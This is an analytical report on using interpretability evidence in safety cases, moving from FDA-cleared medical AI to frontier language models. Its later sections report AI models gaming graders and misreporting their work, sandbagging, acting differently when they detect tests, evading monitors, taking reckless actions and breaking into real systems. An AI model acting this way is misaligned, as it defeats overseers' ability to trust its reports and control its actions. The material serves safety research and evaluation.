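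| | Reference: more than mild disease | Reference: mild or none |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR positive | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR negative | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

The sensitivity was therefore 87.4% and the specificity 89.5%. After adjusting for how they had recruited patients, Abràmoff and colleagues estimated them at 87.2% and 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% set in advance.

These are the clinical results in the FDA's decision summary, and they are reported per patient rather than per lesion. Under the special controls that the FDA attached to this class of device, the manufacturer must give sensitivity and specificity for each result the device reports, describe the algorithms, and deal with failures of subsystems. The design is therefore relevant to the file, but the authorisation rested on the accuracy of the whole system. The 25 missed patients count the same whether a detector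 overlooked their haemorrhages or the last stage gave those haemorrhages too little weight.

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a DeepMind system that uses two networks to assess three-dimensional eye scans. The first labels the tissue in the scan, for example as fluid or as a layer of the retina. The second receives only that tissue map and recommends one of four levels of urgency. Information from the scan can therefore reach the recommendation only through the map, unlike in a driving network that produces a map as a side output.

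The first network was trained on 877 hand-labelled scans and the second on 14,884 scans with known diagnoses. On recorded scans from 997 patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, the recommendation was wrong for 5.5% of patients, about the same error rate as the best specialists in the comparison.

The tissue map was useful when the researchers switched to another make of scanner. The error rate rose to 46.6% because the images looked different. They retrained only the first network, using 152 more labelled scans. The second network needed no change, because fluid on the map still meant fluid. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 errors in 116 patients, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The researchers still checked the repair by testing the final recommendations. This was a research study, so it doesn't show how a regulator would have weighed the map as evidence.

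### Authorised without an intermediate step

The FDA's controls for retinal software apply whether or not a product detects lesions first. Heart monitoring is a more extreme case. *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram* (Attia, Kapa and colleagues, 2019) describes one convolutional network trained to recognise a weak heart pump from an electrocardiogram. In 52,870 patients, it had a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%, judged against ultrasound. Cardiologists have no agreed list of signs in the trace that would let them reach the same answer. The FDA nevertheless cleared an Anumana product from this line of research in 2023.

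US guidance on transparency fits this practice, because a manufacturer can follow it even if nobody understands how the device's network works internally. The FDA, in principles published with the Canadian and British regulators in 2024, describes transparency as communicating a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available, logic". In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the agency recommends telling users about the model, its data, its measured performance and its limitations.

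US law does reward an explanation in one case. It exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a device if a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. However, the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images. It also relies on the professional to make the decision, and a pedestrian near a driverless car has no one in that role.

### Explanations in a medical safety case

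*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid, Lawton and Habli, 2022) examines where explanations could serve as evidence. Its example is a model that advises when an intensive-care patient can come off a ventilator. During development, engineers can check with clinicians whether the measurements that most influence the model make medical sense. Once the model is in use, an explanation of a single recommendation can help a clinician decide whether to follow it, or help investigators after an incident.

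They include this evidence in a safety argument alongside evidence about data and performance, and conclude that explanations are valuable but can't assure safety by themselves. That seems right, and the example is more favorable to explanations than driving would be. The ventilator model's inputs are quantities such as breathing rate, which already have a meaning and a unit, so an influence score for one of them at least refers to something known. When the score is for a patch of pixels, someone still has to work out what the network took from the patch.

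### Why a trial can carry the whole claim

IDx-DR's trial did not need claims about lesions because the condition was common. Of the 819 patients in the analysis, 198 had it, partly because the researchers had sought out people at higher risk. With 198 cases, the 95% margin of error on the sensitivity is about 5 percentage points. If 1 patient in 10,000 had the condition, the researchers would have had to examine about 2 million people to find 198 cases. Road deaths are even rarer per mile, which is why Kalra and Paddock's calculation arrived at hundreds of millions of miles.

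The tolerated error rate matters just as much. IDx-DR missed 12.6% of the patients it should have referred. That rate is 1,400 times the driving network's limit in the invented pedestrian budget, which is 9 failures per 100,000 encounters. Encounters with pedestrians are common enough to test, but failures have to be so rare that a test of 819 encounters would give almost no evidence that the network meets the limit. A screening test can be wrong this often and still do good, because the disease usually progresses slowly and many of these patients would otherwise have had no eye examination that year.

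The trial also measured something narrower than safety. It showed that IDx-DR's result agrees with a reading centre's, but the evidence that referral and treatment save sight comes from elsewhere. "The device detects more-than-mild retinopathy" is therefore an intermediate claim in a longer argument about patients, which also depends on the other components, the doctors and clinics that act on the result. Collins's altitude adviser likewise gives a pilot a result to act on. A network that drives a car can cause harm without anyone acting on its output, so the FDA's willingness to accept an opaque detector is a much weaker precedent for opaque drivers than for other opaque detectors.

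## Interpretability in safety cases for general-purpose AI models

Many language models now run commands, edit code and send messages, so they can do harm before anyone checks their output, just as a driving network can. The top-level claim in a safety case for such a model is about how it behaves in use. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with its developer's intentions.

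A general-purpose AI model is one trained network with no separate module for its goals or knowledge, so a reviewer can't search a list of goals for a dangerous one or confirm that the steps for making a pathogen are missing. Developers mostly test behaviour instead, by giving the model a chance to deceive someone or disable a safeguard and recording what it does. But a language model can detect from the scenario that it is being tested and act differently than it would in real use, which is much less of a worry with a driving network.

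### Claims about goals and beliefs

Good behaviour in a test therefore supports the top-level claim only when combined with further claims, mostly about what happens inside the model.

| Intermediate claim | Where a tester could find correct answers to compare with |
|---|---|
| The model does not recognise the test as a test | Researchers know that it is a test, but not what the model has concluded |
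| The model is not underperforming on purpose | Partly from training it on the task and seeing whether its score jumps |
| The model has no hidden goal that it pursues across many situations | Only from models in which researchers have planted such a goal |
| The model can't carry out a complex plan without writing it down | From problems with known answers, with written reasoning switched off |
| Monitoring would catch an attempt at sabotage | From staged attempts |

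For a pedestrian probe, annotators or a lidar scan can supply the correct answer for every frame. But nobody can label a recording for whether a model would deceive its developers if it expected to succeed, because that tendency may never have shown itself. The model's own answer is poor evidence, because a deceptive model would also deny being deceptive. Researchers can create labelled examples by instructing a model to lie or training it to have a flaw, but probes that detect one kind of staged deception often do badly on another.

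The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has described two roles for interpretability in such an argument. Developers could use it only to detect misalignment, and use a red team (people who try to defeat the method) or other evidence to show that the detection is accurate. Or they could use it to remove the misalignment.

### Anthropic's 2024 sketch

An early version of the scaling policy at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggested that very capable models might need interpretability evidence that catastrophic behaviour is unlikely. Grosse (2024), in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, worked out what such an argument could look like. (ASL-4 is a level in that policy for models that could, for instance, help cause a catastrophe or do AI research autonomously.) The interpretability sketch rests on the claim that the model can't sabotage the organisation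 or undermine oversight without setting off a monitor that reads its features. That claim needs several others:

1. Certain features reliably indicate harmful intent. Researchers would use sparse autoencoders or similar methods to find features that activate when they instruct or push the model to misbehave. Grosse admits that reliable ones are hard to find and that they may also activate in harmless contexts.
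2. The model can't commit sabotage without activating these features. Researchers would suppress the features in deliberately misaligned models and see whether the sabotage stops. However, these models may not resemble one that became misaligned by accident.
3. The model behaves the same whether or not it believes that it is in a test. Researchers would alter the features for that belief and watch for a change in behaviour.
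4. The model can't disguise its activations. Developers would avoid training against the features, so that the model gets no signal about them. Grosse finds it implausible that a model could learn to disguise them anyway, but has no clear picture of how a real safety case would justify this.

As a check on the whole method, a red team would build misaligned models designed to evade it.

The proposed monitoring rule is very strict. If features of "high concern" activate more than a handful of times in deployment, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model holds a billion conversations a year and that a handful means five. A feature that gives a false alarm in one conversation in a million would activate about 1,000 times a year, so the developer would withdraw the model even if it were harmless.

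Features this rare are also hard to discover. Goldowsky-Dill, in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, pointed out that a sparse autoencoder generally learns only features that occur in its data, while a high-concern feature should almost never occur in normal use. Researchers could feed the model transcripts of harmful behaviour from another source, or learn the features before safety training and hope that they carry over. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could show that such features probably transfer to real use, but would find it difficult to be highly confident. A commenter, apparently Grosse, agreed that this was an open problem and suggested a rule based on combinations of features, such as a feature for a harmful plan activating while features for a fictional character don't.

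The claim about necessity looks even weaker. If suppressing a feature stops sabotage in ten test models, those ten models needed it, but another model might commit sabotage through a combination of features that nobody has labelled.

The claim about disguise is easier to test. A commenter on *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* suggested asking Claude for a travel guide to San Francisco that activates its Golden Gate Bridge feature as little as possible, and checking whether larger models are better at this. Grosse concluded that none of the sketches "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

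### Planted flaws as a substitute for labels

Anthropic has made most progress on the last part of the sketch, the exercises with deliberately misaligned models. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covers Claude Opus 4.6, describes four:

- Human investigators found and explained a subtle flaw in a small Claude model. Only in this exercise had the researchers worked hard to make the flaw difficult to find.
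- Automated auditing agents found the odd behaviour in 7 of 10 models with no human help. One of the three they missed was a form of deliberate underperformance on research.
- Four models became subtly misaligned in realistic training. An automated audit rated all four worse than their baselines, and a brief manual review found serious deception in each. The review also found milder problems in all four baselines.
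- A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones. The saboteurs had no explicit training in concealment, so Anthropic concluded only that its audit would probably catch overt sabotage.

These samples are small. Even if the three saboteurs were a random sample of saboteurs, finding all three would show with 95% confidence only that the detection rate is above 37%. Clearing two harmless models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 78%. The larger problem is that researchers chose the flaws, and nobody knows how closely they resemble the flaws that ordinary training produces. Anthropic also hasn't fully repeated the exercises on its most capable models, which are the most likely to evade detection. And because the exercises test an auditing process as a whole, they don't show how much interpretability contributed.

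There is less evidence of feature-based monitoring. In February 2026, Anthropic used another Claude model as its offline monitor for internal coding work, and it checked at least a tenth of most users' prompts.

### From safety cases to risk reports

Anthropic (2025) published a pilot sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4, roughly the kind of affirmative case the company said it had sketched but never completed. No decision under its scaling policy depended on the result. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) described six months of work with information from hundreds of people. The plan was to argue from three pillars (the model's limited capabilities, its alignment and the controls around it), but this proved inadequate for current models. Interpretability would mainly have supported the alignment pillar.

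The February 2026 report instead combines several kinds of evidence. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions as "very low but not negligible". For most of the eight pathways to catastrophe it considered, Anthropic based this rating on a combination of expectations from before training, alignment findings, capability limits and safeguards.

Interpretability is one part of the alignment findings used to assess the claim that Opus 4.6 has no coherent misaligned goals. Researchers spent several person-weeks exploring the model's internals, by hand and with semi-automated tools. Anthropic thought this work would likely, though not certainly, have caught such goals if they were active in many different contexts. It did not think the work would likely catch misalignment that appears only in contexts the researchers hadn't studied.

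That is a fair account of what a few weeks of exploration can support, but it doesn't rule out the most worrying case, a model that turns against its developer only when it sees a particular opportunity. Such a model would behave well in the tests and might show nothing unusual inside during them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the long-term goal of interpretability as something like a precise MRI that fully reveals a model's inner workings. The risk report acknowledges that the research can't yet give a comprehensive picture of a model's goals and reasoning.

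### Does the model know that it is being tested?

Developers have used internal evidence most directly to check their own tests. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios because Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote that it was in a test. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card (the document that a developer publishes about a model's tests) that it expected unspoken awareness in the remaining cases too (quoted in Willison, 2025). At that point, Anthropic was inferring the unspoken awareness from what the model wrote.

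In April 2026, Anthropic searched the activations of Claude Mythos Preview for signs that the model considered its situation a test. Researchers then suppressed the corresponding representations to see whether its behaviour changed (Yalvaçer, *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*). The signs appeared in about 29% of the transcripts from behavioural tests (Rathod, 2026). Suppressing the representations increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in recent earlier models.

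This experiment meets the condition of use better than most of the driving studies, because the researchers changed an internal signal and measured the effect on behaviour, not just on another internal reading. Interpreting the size of that effect also requires comparing it with the effect of an equally strong random change. The meaning of the signal is harder to establish. Researchers can check it against transcripts in which the model writes that it is in a test, but this check misses any cases in which the model detects a test without writing so.

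How much the 29% matters depends on which scenarios it includes. Suppose a developer has 1,000 test transcripts with no serious misbehaviour. If the transcripts are treated as independent, they support a misbehaviour rate below 0.3% by the 3/*n* rule. Discarding the 290 in which the model had apparently noticed the test raises the limit only to 0.42%. But if those 290 include nearly all the scenarios with a tempting chance to do harm, the remaining 710 provide very little evidence about the behaviour that the safety case is meant to rule out.

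Later system cards contain more findings of this kind. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes still takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that its internals indicate awareness that these actions are transgressive. Behavioural tests had already revealed the actions, but the internal evidence helped explain them. The explanation matters because knowingly breaking a rule calls for a different remedy from misunderstanding it.

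Digital Applied (2026) describes another result from the same card. In coding environments with a high risk of gaming the grader, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded, and 6% showed active exploitation of it. The model almost never mentioned this in writing. The awareness affected how it presented its work, for example through extra hedging, and not the code itself. An Anthropic card cited in METR's May 2026 risk report, as summarised in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), describes an agent that widened a confidence interval to make a cheated answer look plausible while features for "strategic manipulation" were active. (METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.)

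In most of these cases, internal evidence weakened the safety argument or explained a failure. The assessment of Opus 4.6 comes closest to using such evidence as support, but the lack of a finding gave only limited reassurance about one kind of misalignment.

Behaviour also led Anthropic to change its overall rating. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment, and the later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains the new rating, "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In several incidents, Claude models broke into real systems after being told that they were in a simulation. A reading of "this is a test" from the activations could have matched the model's belief, although the belief was false. A developer therefore also needs the claim that the model does not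 mistake real use for a test.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with access to unredacted versions. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also drew on other nonpublic evidence. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, METR judged that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly but could have analysed some of it further. According to an automated summary, PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, two of METR's concerns were that the model's awareness of testing may have weakened the alignment assessment and that some misaligned behaviour may have gone undetected.

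### An outside review of DeepMind's case

DeepMind's scheming case argues that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one. The case relies on the model's poor performance on behavioural tests and avoids claims about the model's goals.

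*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines DeepMind's argument using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, but found that it didn't define "severe harm", specify whether "the model" includes tools and memory, or describe the oversight in place. It was also unclear whether any deployment decision had depended on the argument.

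The reviewers looked for cases of severe harm without exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and in 2012 a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes. These cases count against DeepMind's premise that ordinary oversight prevents people without such stealth from causing severe harm. Neither was sabotage, though, so they don't show that a scheming model would succeed.

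The reviewers then weighed the test results by comparing likelihoods, as in Good's measure. The results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not show top-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. The findings for situational awareness were similar.

They gave no numbers in their main assessment because the likelihoods were highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two people who did the weighing found that it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were "not directly useful". They still recommend trying it if time permits.

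Sandbagging shows why the numbers are so hard to choose. A model without stealth would fail the tests, but so would a capable model that was hiding its ability, so what a failure implies depends on how likely one thought sandbagging was beforehand. The reviewers note that DeepMind offers no proof that sandbagging is absent, and that the tests measure behaviour while the claim is about the absence of a dangerous internal capability. In their view, behavioural tests of a black-box model can't by themselves justify such a high-stakes decision. A reliable internal sign of sandbagging would help, but a deception probe trained on role-play transferred worst to sandbagging.

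The reviewers also wanted evidence that better tests or probes could not provide, about the developer's processes and organisation. Other safety-critical industries require such evidence alongside product tests. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the related criticism that alignment safety cases in general rarely consider how to manage hazards throughout a system's life. This omission especially matters for an argument from inability, because developers are working to improve some of the abilities that the argument relies on the model lacking.

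### Mechanistic evidence and human understanding

Mechanistic evidence is recognized but rarely used in the literature on AI safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* reviews 112 studies, plus seven added separately, and sorts their evidence into seven families. Six studies explicitly use mechanistic evidence, the fewest for any family, compared with about 40 that use empirical evidence such as tests and red-teaming. The search ended in August 2025, so it misses system cards published since then.

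The taxonomy recommends mechanistic evidence mainly for arguments about causes and capabilities. In one pattern, a test reveals that a model leaks its hidden instructions, researchers analyse the mechanism, and developers use the analysis to add a filter. A new behavioural test then checks whether the filter works. The zebra crossing repair in the driving example was also guided by an internal finding and checked through behaviour.

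In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (August 2026) worry that time pressure and AI-written documents let companies produce a safety case that nobody properly understands. They suggest that a decision-maker should submit a personal statement of their understanding, supported by tests of whether they can explain, reason about, predict from, challenge and revise the argument. The statement would also list what they don't understand and whether it matters.

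The method also requires looking for simplifications and explaining why each is true enough for the decision. "This feature represents deception" would be a good candidate. A manager who could describe when that label fails could better judge what it means when a monitor raises no alarm than one who knew only the monitor's accuracy.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write safety-critical code. They devised tests for the decision-maker but haven't yet given them to anyone. They also found that such a company would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, like one it might get for a component it buys, but that frontier developers don't supply one.

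### What the rules ask for

Neither of the main rules for general-purpose AI models requires evidence from inside the models. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, developers who follow it need a risk-management framework, state-of-the-art evaluations and a report to the EU's AI Office. Its example evaluation methods include benchmarks, red-teaming and deliberately misaligned models. A developer could include interpretability findings, much as a car maker could under the new UN rules.

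California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, including any in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law doesn't specify how to tell deception from error. If a coding agent reports that it ran a security check when it didn't, investigators can tell from the log that the report was false, but they may need evidence from inside the model to judge whether the agent had lost track of its work or was hiding the omission.
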